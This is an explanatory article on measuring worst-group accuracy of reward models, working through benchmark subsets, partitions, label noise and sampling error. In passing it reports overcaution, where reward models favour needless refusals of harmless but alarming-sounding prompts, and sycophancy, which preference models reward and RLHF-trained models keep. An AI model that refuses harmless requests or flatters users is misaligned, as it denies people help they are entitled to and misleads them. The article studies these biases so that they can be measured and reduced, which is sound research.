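# Measuring the worst-group accuracy of reward models reliably

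## Preference accuracy, groups and the benchmarks that report them

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the part of its test data where it does worst. Researchers now often report it for reward models, which read a prompt and a language model's answer and return a number that should be higher for better answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. Developers also use reward models without further training, in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the answer with the highest score. A systematic error in the scores affects the text people read, so researchers test the reward model on its own first.

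### Scoring a reward model

The raw material for both training and testing is the preference pair: one prompt with two answers, where a human rater or an automatic check has marked one answer as better (the "chosen" answer) and the other as worse (the "rejected" answer). Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected answers, and $R(x,y)$ for the score. The usual training recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would pick the chosen answer:

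$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r))}}$$

Training pushes this probability up across many thousands of pairs. A test keeps only the sign of the gap. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, count a pair as a win when the chosen answer gets the higher score, and preference accuracy is the share of wins. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it as

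$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of test pairs, $|D|$ is their number, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. Accuracy is therefore a plain average of zeros and ones, and a model that scores at random gets about 50%.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One public reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a third answer with the same mistake and an extra closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. The model scored the correct answer above one wrong answer and below the other, for an accuracy of 50% on the two pairs.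 Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so the 0.01-point win counts as much as a 10-point win would.

Some tests compare more than two answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one correct answer next to three wrong ones and gives the reward model full credit only if the correct answer scores above all three. Random scoring then gives 25%, so a score of 45% is well above chance on this test but would be below chance on a test made of pairs. A language model that judges answers on a scale from 1 to 10 often gives several the same mark. *RewardBench 2* then gives partial credit if the correct answer shares the top mark: half a point if it ties with one other answer, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

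Preference accuracy partly predicts how well a reward model performs in use. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers on maths, coding, factual and instruction-following tasks. Average benchmark score correlated with task performance at 0.87. The relationship was weaker for RLHF, where several of the highest-scoring reward models did poorly as training signals when they descended from a different base model than the language model being trained.

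### Group accuracy, two averages and a minimum

Suppose the test pairs fall into $G$ groups that do not overlap: maths questions, safety questions and so on. Each group has a true accuracy $p_g$, the probability that the reward model correctly orders a fresh pair from the same source. Nobody can observe $p_g$ directly. A tester has $n_g$ pairs from the group, counts $k_g$ wins, and estimates

$$\hat p_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

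There are two common ways to average the groups. The pooled average lumps all $N=\sum_g n_g$ pairs together, so large groups count for more, while the macro average takes the unweighted mean of the group accuracies:

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_g k_g}{N} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\hat p_g \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \hat p_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the true accuracies:

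$$p_{\min} = \min_g\, p_g$$

The worst-group accuracy that papers report is almost always the lowest observed score, $\min_g \hat p_g$, which is a somewhat unreliable estimate of the lowest true accuracy, $p_{\min}$. Each $\hat p_g$ carries sampling error, so the group with the lowest observed score may not be the group with the lowest true accuracy. Picking the minimum also tends to select groups whose observed scores fell below their true accuracy by chance. The lowest observed score is still useful, but it has to be distinguished from $p_{\min}$.

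The minimum group accuracy $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the reward model's accuracy on any mix of the groups it may encounter in use. If $q_g$ is the share of prompts from group $g$, with shares that add up to 1, the model's accuracy on the mix is $\sum_g q_g p_g$. This is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them, and it equals $p_{\min}$ when all the prompts come from the worst group. The pooled and macro averages of the true accuracies are the special cases $q_g = n_g/N$ and $q_g = 1/G$, and neither necessarily matches the mix that users send. The bound does not cover prompts outside the listed groups, on which accuracy can be even lower.

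The argument comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which made it in terms of training loss. The paper popularised the measure along with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With ordinary training, its models reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on bird photographs but only 60.0% on the worst group. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for celebrity faces, and 82.5% and 65.7% for pairs of sentences. Most waterbirds in the photographs appeared against water, so a classifier that relied on the background could classify most of them correctly but fail on waterbirds on land.

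The spurious feature in reward modeling is usually length, which plays the same role as the water background. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer is the chosen one in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. If the share is 60%, a "reward model" that only counts words has a pooled accuracy of 60%. That looks respectable, given that Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on several older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because human raters often disagree. But the word counter's accuracy is 100% on pairs where the chosen answer is longer and 0% on the rest.

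Flattery poses a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference models favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that sycophancy persists in models trained with human feedback. If most flattering answers in a test set are also decent, a reward model that favours flattery loses little average accuracy. Evaluators can see the loss only if they build a group of pairs in which the flattering answer is worse.

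### Three benchmarks and their subsets

Most published group scores for reward models come from benchmarks whose designers divided them into named domains. The table gives the sizes of three widely used benchmarks, taken from the papers that introduced them.

| Benchmark | Domain | Items | What the items contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | 5 subsets of 28 to 100 pairs: clearly better against clearly worse chat answers |
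| | Chat Hard | 456 | 6 subsets of 37 to 134 pairs: close calls and trick answers |
| | Safety | 740 | 5 subsets of 100 to 250 pairs: harmful answers and needless refusals |
| | Reasoning | 1,431 | 7 subsets of 164 to 447 pairs: wrong maths and buggy code |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 129 | Answers with inserted factual errors |
| | Code | 228 | Programs that fail their tests |
| | Math | 529 | Wrong solutions |
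| | Safety | 441 | 284 prompts that call for refusal, 157 that call for an answer |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Answers with false statements |
| | Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Answers that break an explicit constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| | Math | 183 | Wrong solutions |
| | Safety | 450 | Wrong choices between refusing and complying |
| | Focus | 495 | Answers that miss the question |
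| | Ties | 102 | Questions with several equally good answers |

RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, has 2,985 pairs in 23 subsets. The smallest subset, MT Bench Easy, has 28 pairs, and four others have fewer than 50. Lambert and colleagues pool the pairs within each domain, except in Reasoning, where they weight the 447 maths pairs to count as much in total as the 984 code pairs. One maths pair therefore counts as much as 2.2 code pairs. The final score is the weighted mean of the four domain scores and the score on a fifth section of older test sets, which gets half weight. The best model in their 2024 paper, ArmoRM, had a final score of 89.0 but scored 76.8 on Chat Hard, its weakest domain of the four.

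RM-Bench has fewer prompts, 1,327, but uses each one nine times. (The paper gives 183 chat prompts in its text and 129 in its table. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), who ran the benchmark for *Beyond Rubrics*, also count 129.) Liu and colleagues had a language model write each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The benchmark reports accuracy separately for three groups of three pairs. In Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. These groups cut across the four domains, so one can also take the worst accuracy over combinations of domain and difficulty. The nine pairs for a prompt share their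 content, so 129 chat prompts supply much less information than 1,161 independent pairs would.

The length problem appears in real models when RM-Bench results are split by difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B five times on a public preference dataset. Mean accuracy was 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, for an overall RM-Bench score of 66.9%. The same models averaged 77.4% on RewardBench 2, and a reader couldn't tell from that score that they do worse than chance when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. In 2024, Liu and colleagues had already reported 46.6% accuracy under style interference for Skywork-Reward, then among the strongest reward models available.

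RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in the best-of-four format, about 70% of them with prompts from real users. Prompts in its Ties subset have many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). The Ties score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It is therefore not strictly a preference accuracy, although it appears in the same table as five scores that are.

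The final score on RewardBench 2 is the macro average of the six domains, and the weights this implies are easy to work out. With $G$ groups, one item in group $g$ contributes $1/(G\,n_g)$ to the macro average:

$$\text{Ties: } \frac{1}{6\times 102} \approx 0.163 \text{ points} \qquad \text{Factuality: } \frac{1}{6\times 475} \approx 0.035 \text{ points}$$

In the macro average, one Ties item weighs $475/102 \approx 4.7$ times as much as one Factuality item. In a pooled average, every item would contribute the same amount, about 0.054 percentage points of the final score. There is a fair case for the macro average, since factual accuracy doesn't matter more than instruction following merely because its prompts were easier to collect. However, it lets a handful of items in a small domain move the final score.

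The choice of average can change a reward model's score by several points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the results of Malik and colleagues, scored 84.6 on Factuality, 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following, 77.6 on Math, 96.7 on Safety, 98.4 on Focus and 81.2 on Ties. The macro average of these scores is 84.1. Weighting them by domain size gives 88.7, because Focus and Safety, the model's two strongest domains, make up half the benchmark. The lowest observed score is 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following, or 106 correct items out of 160.

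All 21 of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on Precise Instruction Following, with values from 35.0 to 66.3. Because these models all do worst in the same domain, the most likely explanation is that the domain is hard, and a low minimum there is weak evidence of hidden biases of the kind that RM-Bench Hard exposes. The domain still had the lowest score in June 2026. Yue and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge and measured 45.0% on Precise Instruction Following, against an average of 68.3%. Adding a written evaluation guide to the judge's prompt raised the domain's score to 76.1% and the average to 86.8%, but the domain remained the lowest. Their averages leave out Ties, so they are not directly comparable with those of Malik and colleagues. They also set aside 100 items per domain for writing the guides, which left 60 items, each run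 three times, for measuring the worst group's score.

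## How the choice of subsets decides the worst group

Precise Instruction Following is the worst group of RewardBench 2 because of how the benchmark's designers divided the items into six domains. If they had divided the same items differently, the same reward models would have a different worst group and probably a different worst-group accuracy.

### Splitting a group can only lower the minimum

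Suppose a tester divides group $g$ into parts. Part $j$ holds a share $w_j$ of the group's pairs, the shares add up to 1, and the reward model has true accuracy $p_{g,j}$ on that part. The accuracy on the whole group is a weighted mean of the accuracies on the parts, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them:

$$p_g=\sum_j w_j\,p_{g,j}\;\ge\;\min_j\,p_{g,j}$$

If $g$ was the worst group, at least one of its parts is at least as bad, so the minimum falls or stays the same. If another group was the worst, that group remains after the split, so the minimum cannot rise.

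The argument covers only splits. A partition by topic and a partition by answer length cut across each other, and nobody can tell in advance which has the lower minimum. At the extreme, every pair forms its own group, and worst-group accuracy is 0% for any reward model that gets a single pair wrong. The true minimum over RewardBench's 23 subsets is therefore never above the minimum over its four domains, and comparing one model's figure on the first with another's on the second makes no sense. (With finite samples, the extra groups also add noise, which pushes the lowest observed score down further.)

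RM-Bench's Safety domain shows how large the effect can be. Its 157 prompts that call for an answer only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Take a hypothetical reward model that favours refusals too much and scores 95% on the 284 harmful prompts and 45% on these harmless ones. Its accuracy on Safety as a whole is

$$\frac{284\times 0.95+157\times 0.45}{441}\approx 0.77$$

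This model scores 77% but does worse than random guessing on harmless prompts. RM-Bench's official scoring weights harmless and harmful prompts by their number and then averages the four domains, so the 157 harmless prompts account for only about 9% of the final score.

In a similar real case, Wang and colleagues retrained their Gemma 2 9B reward model on reweighted data to reduce its length bias, and the retrained model began to score refusals to harmless prompts above good answers. The effect was strongest on the Easy pairs. The table gives mean accuracy over five training runs. The pooled Safety row is computed from the two rows below it.

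| RM-Bench Easy pairs | Original training (%) | Reweighted training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Math | 88.7 | 77.3 |
| Safety, pooled | 98.1 | 78.3 |
| Safety, prompts that call for refusal | 99.1 | 92.8 |
| Safety, prompts that call for an answer | 96.3 | 52.2 |

On the four official domains, the worst group after retraining is Chat, and the minimum accuracy has dropped from 73.0% to 65.5%. When Safety is split in two, the worst group is its harmless prompts, and the minimum has dropped to 52.2%. A reader who saw only the four-domain table would look for a problem in Chat and could easily miss the larger one in Safety.

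Merging groups has the opposite effect. RewardBench, for instance, keeps Chat and Chat Hard as separate domains. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models and tested them on this benchmark. The table shows four of these reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows what the minimum would be if the two chat domains were merged, with each pair counting equally.

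| Base model | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Lowest domain | Lowest with one chat domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 (Chat Hard) | 64.7 (Safety) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 68.2 (Chat Hard) | 80.1 (Chat) |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 71.3 (Chat Hard) | 74.0 (Reasoning) |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 70.8 (Chat Hard) | 81.6 (Chat) |

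Chat Hard is the worst domain for all four models. If Chat and Chat Hard were merged, the worst domain would be Safety for one model, Reasoning for another and chat for the other two. Hermes 3 has the highest worst-domain accuracy of the four with the actual domains but would have only the third highest after the merger. Ahrabian and colleagues report that all their models score about 90 to 95% on the separate Chat domain, so it is never the worst and barely distinguishes the models.

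### Topic, surface attributes, edited text and raters

Most benchmarks divide their data by topic. Topic groups show where a reward model lacks skill, so a developer can respond by collecting more code or maths data. They are poor at exposing a bias that affects every topic, because each topic contains pairs where the bias helps and pairs where it hurts. The original model of Wang and colleagues shows this, because its results are broken down by both topic and style. Depending on how the data is divided, the same five training runs have the following worst groups.

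| Partition of RM-Bench | Worst group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four topics | Code | 51.4 |
| Three style levels (Easy, Normal, Hard) | Hard | 42.4 |
| Topic and style together, Safety in two parts | Math, Hard | 21.4 |

Math averages 56.9% over the three style levels, about five points above Code, so it is not the worst topic. But the reward model gets 88.7% of Easy math pairs right and only 21.4% of Hard ones, where the wrong solution is longer or better formatted. A model that knew no math and ignored style would get 50%, so the low Hard score comes from a systematic preference for style and is weak evidence about the model's mathematical skill.

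Testers can look for such a preference by grouping pairs according to which answer has more of a surface attribute. For length, one group holds the pairs where the chosen answer is longer and the other holds those where the rejected answer is longer. RM-Bench's style levels group pairs in a similar way, using length and formatting together. In the RM-Bench scores that Wang and colleagues reproduce for 17 published reward models, every model scores lowest on Hard, one of the three levels. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B have almost the same average, 72.1% and 72.2%, but score 62.8% and 47.8% on Hard.

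In naturally occurring pairs, however, length is correlated with content. The chosen answer is usually much longer than the rejected one when the prompt is harmless and the wrong answer is a refusal, but it is often a short refusal when the prompt is harmful. A reward model that favors refusals too much would therefore do badly on the "chosen answer longer" group, and a tester could mistake this for a bias against long answers.

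RM-Bench's rewritten answers avoid much of this problem. They let a test compare the same content with and without an attribute, so a difference in accuracy mostly reflects the edit, although rewriting can still change the content a little. But the Hard group combines three comparisons. It pairs a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one, a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one in Markdown, and a detailed plain right answer with a detailed wrong one in Markdown. Only the last isolates formatting. When Wang and colleagues examined their reweighting of the training data, its link with bullet points and headings almost vanished among pairs of similar length. They concluded that they had intervened on length and had not separately reduced the formatting bias. The Hard score still rose, so a higher Hard score doesn't prove that a reward model's bias toward Markdown is gone. Tests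 of this kind also cover only the biases that someone thought to write edits for.

Grouping by annotator demographics divides the people who judged the pairs rather than the pairs themselves. The same pair can appear in two groups with opposite labels, for example when younger raters prefer one answer and older raters prefer the other. This grouping shows whose preferences the reward model reproduces, which grouping by topic or length cannot do. If most training labels come from one population, the model may agree more with those raters than with others.

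Some of that gap is unavoidable. Suppose two groups of raters judge the same pairs and disagree on a share $d$ of them. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so on a disputed pair it agrees with one group and contradicts the other. The two accuracies, $A_1$ and $A_2$, therefore satisfy

$$A_1+A_2\;\le\;2(1-d)+d\;=\;2-d \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \min(A_1,A_2)\;\le\;1-\frac{d}{2}$$

If two groups of annotators disagree on 30% of pairs, a reward model's accuracy on the worse-served group cannot exceed 85%, however good the model is. The model may also score low on one group only because that group's members disagree with each other more. Splitting results by annotator group also requires records of who judged each pair, which do not exist where a program checked the answers, as with RM-Bench's code and maths pairs.

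The worst group may also be a combination of demographic traits. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) studied a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied significantly across combinations of age and race, so a tester who checked age and race separately could have missed the patients with the largest errors. The maths pairs in the table above are similar, with topic and style in place of age and race.

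### When the lowest score is not the weakest spot

Even with a sensible partition, the reward model may not be weakest in the group with the lowest score, because the floor and ceiling for scores vary between groups.

The floor is the score that guessing would give, which is 50% on a pair and 25% on a best-of-four item. One rough correction rescales the accuracy $p$ by the chance level $c$, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

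$$s=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

Corrected for guessing, the 45.0% that Yue and colleagues measured on Precise Instruction Following becomes $(0.45-0.25)/0.75\approx 0.27$, and the 51.4% on RM-Bench Code becomes $(0.514-0.5)/0.5\approx 0.03$. The lower raw score is therefore clearly better than chance, while the higher one is barely better. These scores come from different models on different tests, but the same problem arises whenever someone takes the minimum raw accuracy over subsets from both benchmarks.

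A best-of-four score cannot be converted exactly into a pair accuracy, but it can be used to bound it. If the model gets a share $a$ of the items right, it wins all three comparisons on those items and between zero and two of the three on the rest. Ignoring ties, its pair accuracy therefore lies between $a$ and $(2+a)/3$. For $a=45\%$, that is anywhere from 45%, which is below chance, to 82%, which is quite good.

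The ceiling depends on the labels. Suppose a share $e$ of the pairs in a subset have their labels the wrong way round, and that these errors are unrelated to what the reward model gets right. A model that orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly then gets an observed accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)\,e$$

and a perfect model gets $1-e$. With 18% wrong labels, a model that is right 85% of the time scores about 72%. The same model could be right only 75% of the time on a subset with clean labels, and the noisy subset would still look like its worst group.

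Wrong labels may well be that common. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the test split of HH-RLHF, which has 8,552 pairs of responses that human raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They flagged 450 pairs as suspicious by checking how a language model's confidence in each label changed when it saw similar pairs. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the suspicious pairs and 18.4% of randomly drawn ones. If its judgments of the random pairs are right, a perfect reward model would score about 82% on this test.

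However, when Song and colleagues repeated the check with models from two other developers, all three judges agreed on just 48% of the pairs. All three confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed in the audit. If verdicts on random pairs held up at the same rate, about 4% of labels would be wrong and the ceiling would be about 96%. The true values probably lie between these estimates and the earlier ones, and finding them would take careful human relabelling.

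Errors of this kind matter more for a minimum than for an average. Repairing or removing the 191 errors raised one model's accuracy only from 68.45% to 69.18%. If all 191 were in one subset of 500 pairs, they would cap accuracy on that subset at 62%. A tester therefore needs an error rate for each subset, but the 18.4% covers the whole split, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. The labels for these two kinds of conversation could easily be wrong in different ways. In the training split, the audit found pairs where raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Such errors would lower a cautious reward model's accuracy on a safety subset without affecting its accuracy on the others.

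The source of the labels gives some indication of which subsets to check first for label errors. In RM-Bench, unit tests settle the code pairs and reference answers settle the maths pairs. For chat, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the benchmark's designers inserted factual errors into it to make the rejected one, so any mistake in the original would be in both. The extreme case is several older preference sets, for which Lambert and colleagues give a ceiling of 60 to 70%. If the minimum for RewardBench included its section of older sets, that section would probably be the worst group for most good models.

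The Ties score in RewardBench 2 is not a plain accuracy, and its floor and ceiling are not comparable to those of the other subsets. With four right answers and three wrong ones, for example, random scores would rank all the right answers above the wrong ones once in 35 tries. This is a good reason to leave Ties out when taking the minimum over subsets.

### The worst case over all large subpopulations

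One response to these problems is to give up on naming the groups. Li and colleagues choose a minimum size instead, and ask for the worst performance over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. They write this in terms of loss. For accuracy, let $Z$ stand for the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as topic and length gap, and let $a(Z)$ be the reward model's accuracy on pairs with those attributes. A distribution $Q$ of attributes counts as a subpopulation of the full distribution $P$ if

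$$P=b\,Q+(1-b)\,Q' \quad\text{for some } b\ge\alpha$$

where $Q'$ is whatever remains. The worst-case accuracy is the lowest mean of $a(Z)$ over all such $Q$. Finding it sounds like a search through infinitely many groups, but the answer has a simple form. Rank the pairs by $a(Z)$, keep the worst share $\alpha$ and take the average:

$$A_\alpha=\min_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[a(Z)\big]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F^{-1}(t)\,dt$$

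where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the value of $a(Z)$ below which a share $t$ of the pairs fall. In finance, the corresponding average of the worst losses is the conditional value-at-risk.

As a worked example, let $Z$ be the combination of topic and style in the RM-Bench results above, with Safety split into two parts, which gives 15 cells. Each prompt supplies the same number of pairs to each style level, so Math Hard holds $529/(3\times 1{,}327)\approx 13.3\%$ of all pairs. It also has the lowest accuracy, 21.4%. Code Hard adds 5.7% of the pairs at 29.1% accuracy, and Chat Hard supplies the last percentage point needed to reach $\alpha=20\%$, at 29.9%. The weighted mean accuracy over this 20% of pairs is 24.0%.

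| Smallest share allowed ($\alpha$) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% (all pairs) | 69.2 |
| 50% | 45.8 |
| 20% | 24.0 |
| 13% or less | 21.4 |

For small $\alpha$, the measure equals the minimum over the 15 cells. For larger $\alpha$, unlike the minimum, it shows how widespread low accuracy is. Accuracy is below 50% on a suitably chosen half of the benchmark.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing $\alpha$. A tester can use the size of the smallest group that must be protected. In the warfarin data, patients over 50 in the least represented racial group make up 5%, so they set $\alpha$ to 5%. Or the tester can fix the lowest acceptable performance and report the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst case still meets it. For the RM-Bench example, with a minimum accuracy of 50%, this $\alpha$ is about 57%. Only subpopulations with at least that share of the pairs are sure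 to reach chance, so the reward model can score below chance on more than half of the benchmark.

When the attributes are continuous, the tester cannot look up $a(Z)$ in a table and has to estimate it. Li and colleagues train a model on one part of the test data to predict the loss from $Z$. They then rank the other part by predicted loss and average the predictions over the worst share. Because prediction errors would distort this average, they add a correction equal to the mean gap between actual and predicted loss in that share.

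The designer's influence has not gone away, though, because somebody still chooses $Z$. If $Z$ is too coarse, the measure misses the failures within each cell. If $Z$ identifies every individual pair, $a(Z)$ is always 0 or 1 and the worst share simply fills up with mistakes. For a model with overall accuracy $\bar a$, the result is

$$A_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{1-\bar a}{\alpha}\Big)$$

A model with 90% accuracy gets 50% at $\alpha=20\%$, whether its mistakes are scattered at random or all fall on pairs where the rejected answer is longer. The measure then depends only on the average accuracy.

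### The worst case over test mixes

A different approach keeps the groups and varies their proportions. With two groups on which the model has accuracies $a$ and $b$, a test in which the first group makes up a share $q$ gives

$$A(q)=q\,a+(1-q)\,b=b+q\,(a-b)$$

This is linear in $q$, so its minimum is at $q=0$ or $q=1$. If $a$ is the larger accuracy, the worst mix is $q=0$, which contains only the second group. The hypothetical over-refusing model above has an accuracy of $45+50q$ percent, where $q$ is the share of harmful prompts. That is 77% on RM-Bench's mix and 50% if one prompt in ten is harmful, a share that seems closer to what an ordinary assistant receives.

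Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on a mix made up entirely of the worst group, which may never occur in use. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that the range of mixes can be restricted if there is good reason to expect group proportions close to those in the training data. The worst case is then a mixture of groups, which gives a less pessimistic estimate than the lowest group accuracy.

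*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses worst-case accuracy over mixes to test a method called CARD. CARD trains an encoder that turns each text into a short list of numbers and pushes some of them to be statistically independent of a known bias, such as the presence of a flattering phrase. The reward model then receives only those numbers. The paper compares CARD with an ordinary reward model trained on text representations from BERT, an older language model, and with CRM, a version that adds a penalty for depending on the biased attribute.

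The flattery test used questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. The chosen response was always the correct one. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right." came before the chosen response in 80% of the prompts where the user's suggestion was correct, and before the rejected response in 20% of the prompts where it was wrong. A reward model can therefore learn that the phrase signals a good answer. The test sets varied the 80% share from 10% to 80%, and the 20% share moved in the opposite direction. The second test used shoe reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. In training, all positive reviews mentioned colour and all negative ones mentioned size. The share of test reviews that followed this pattern ranged from 0 to 100%. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the test mixes.

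| Reward model | Flattery | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The review test includes the mix in which no review follows the training pattern, so the lowest score for a model that relies on the pattern is its accuracy on the worst group alone. The ordinary model scores 0.31, far below chance, which shows that it learned to treat colour as a sign of praise.

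The flattery test stops at 10%. If the user's suggestion is right in half of the prompts, the hardest mix has the flattering phrase on the rejected response in only $0.5\times 0.9=45\%$ of pairs. If a reward model scored 47% overall and 80% on the other pairs, its accuracy on that 45% would be about 7%. The flattery column is therefore an upper bound on worst-group accuracy, possibly a loose one.

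It's not clear how much of CARD's gain on the reviews comes from removing the bias. Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on only the encoder outputs meant to carry the bias, and its worst-case accuracy was 0.53. A model trained on all the outputs reached 0.55. The ordinary model reached only 0.31, so most of the improvement seems to come from the encoder itself, and only the last few points from leaving out the biased outputs.

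Their main metric was instead the gap between each model and a reference trained on data without the inserted bias. On the flattery test, CARD stayed within 0.05 of the reference at every mix, while the ordinary model fell more than 0.15 short at some. This metric avoids the ceiling problem because wrong labels lower the reference's score too. But it requires a version of the training data without the bias, which a tester has only after deliberately inserting the bias.

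### Fixed groups against designers' categories

Fixed groups are arbitrary. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on its worst domain is 53.7% or 64.7%, depending on whether two kinds of chat are separated. Fixed groups also miss combinations, such as that of maths and style. A good score on a group does not guarantee good performance on every kind of pair within it. Jo and colleagues found that existing robust training methods failed when only the split of small-group examples between training and test changed.

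Still, groups fixed in advance have practical advantages over the other measures. A developer who learns that a reward model scores 52.2% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous knows what to fix, but one who learns only that the score is 24.0% on the worst fifth has to go back to the data to find out what that fifth contains. Two laboratories can compare results on the same fixed groups without sharing a model that predicts losses. Fixing the groups in advance also stops people from picking them to suit the results, which is tempting when they search through the scores afterwards.

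The alternatives also involve arbitrary choices. Li and colleagues leave the tester to choose $Z$ and $\alpha$, and the worst case over mixes requires groups to mix. The objection therefore supports improving fixed groups more than abandoning them. A group should at least not combine prompts that call for opposite behaviour, as the pooled Safety domain does, and a partition by topic should be crossed with at least one attribute that reward models are known to exploit. For RM-Bench this means using the 15 cells of the worked example and reporting the worst-case curve over $\alpha$ next to their minimum, to show whether the failure is confined to a small part of the data. These groups are smaller, with 129 prompts in each chat cell and 157 in each cell for harmless safety prompts.

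## Sampling error in small subsets

A group of 129 or 157 prompts gives only a rough estimate of a reward model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 50%, the model could easily score 46% on one sample of that size and 54% on the next. A short calculation gives the size of this error and the number of prompts needed to reduce it to a chosen level.

### The standard error and the Wilson interval

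Let $X_i$ equal 1 if the model orders pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. If the true accuracy is $p$, then $X_i$ has mean $p$. Because $X_i^2=X_i$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i)=\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of wins in $n$ pairs has variance $n\,p(1-p)$. Dividing the wins by $n$ to get the observed accuracy $\hat p$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

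$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Sampling error is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 100%. It falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

In reasonably large samples, the observed accuracy $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy $p$ about 95% of the time. Testers don't know $p$, so they usually estimate the standard error from $\hat p$ and report $\hat p\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, the simple or Wald interval. For 160 items at 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.95 points and the 95% margin is ±7.7 points. For 28 pairs at 90%, the standard error is 5.7 points and the margin is ±11.1 points.

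| Subset | Items | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Margin at 90% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, MT Bench Easy | 28 | ±18.5 | ±11.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | ±7.7 | ±4.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 183 | ±7.2 | ±4.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 475 | ±4.5 | ±2.7 |
| RewardBench, Safety (all five subsets) | 740 | ±3.6 | ±2.2 |

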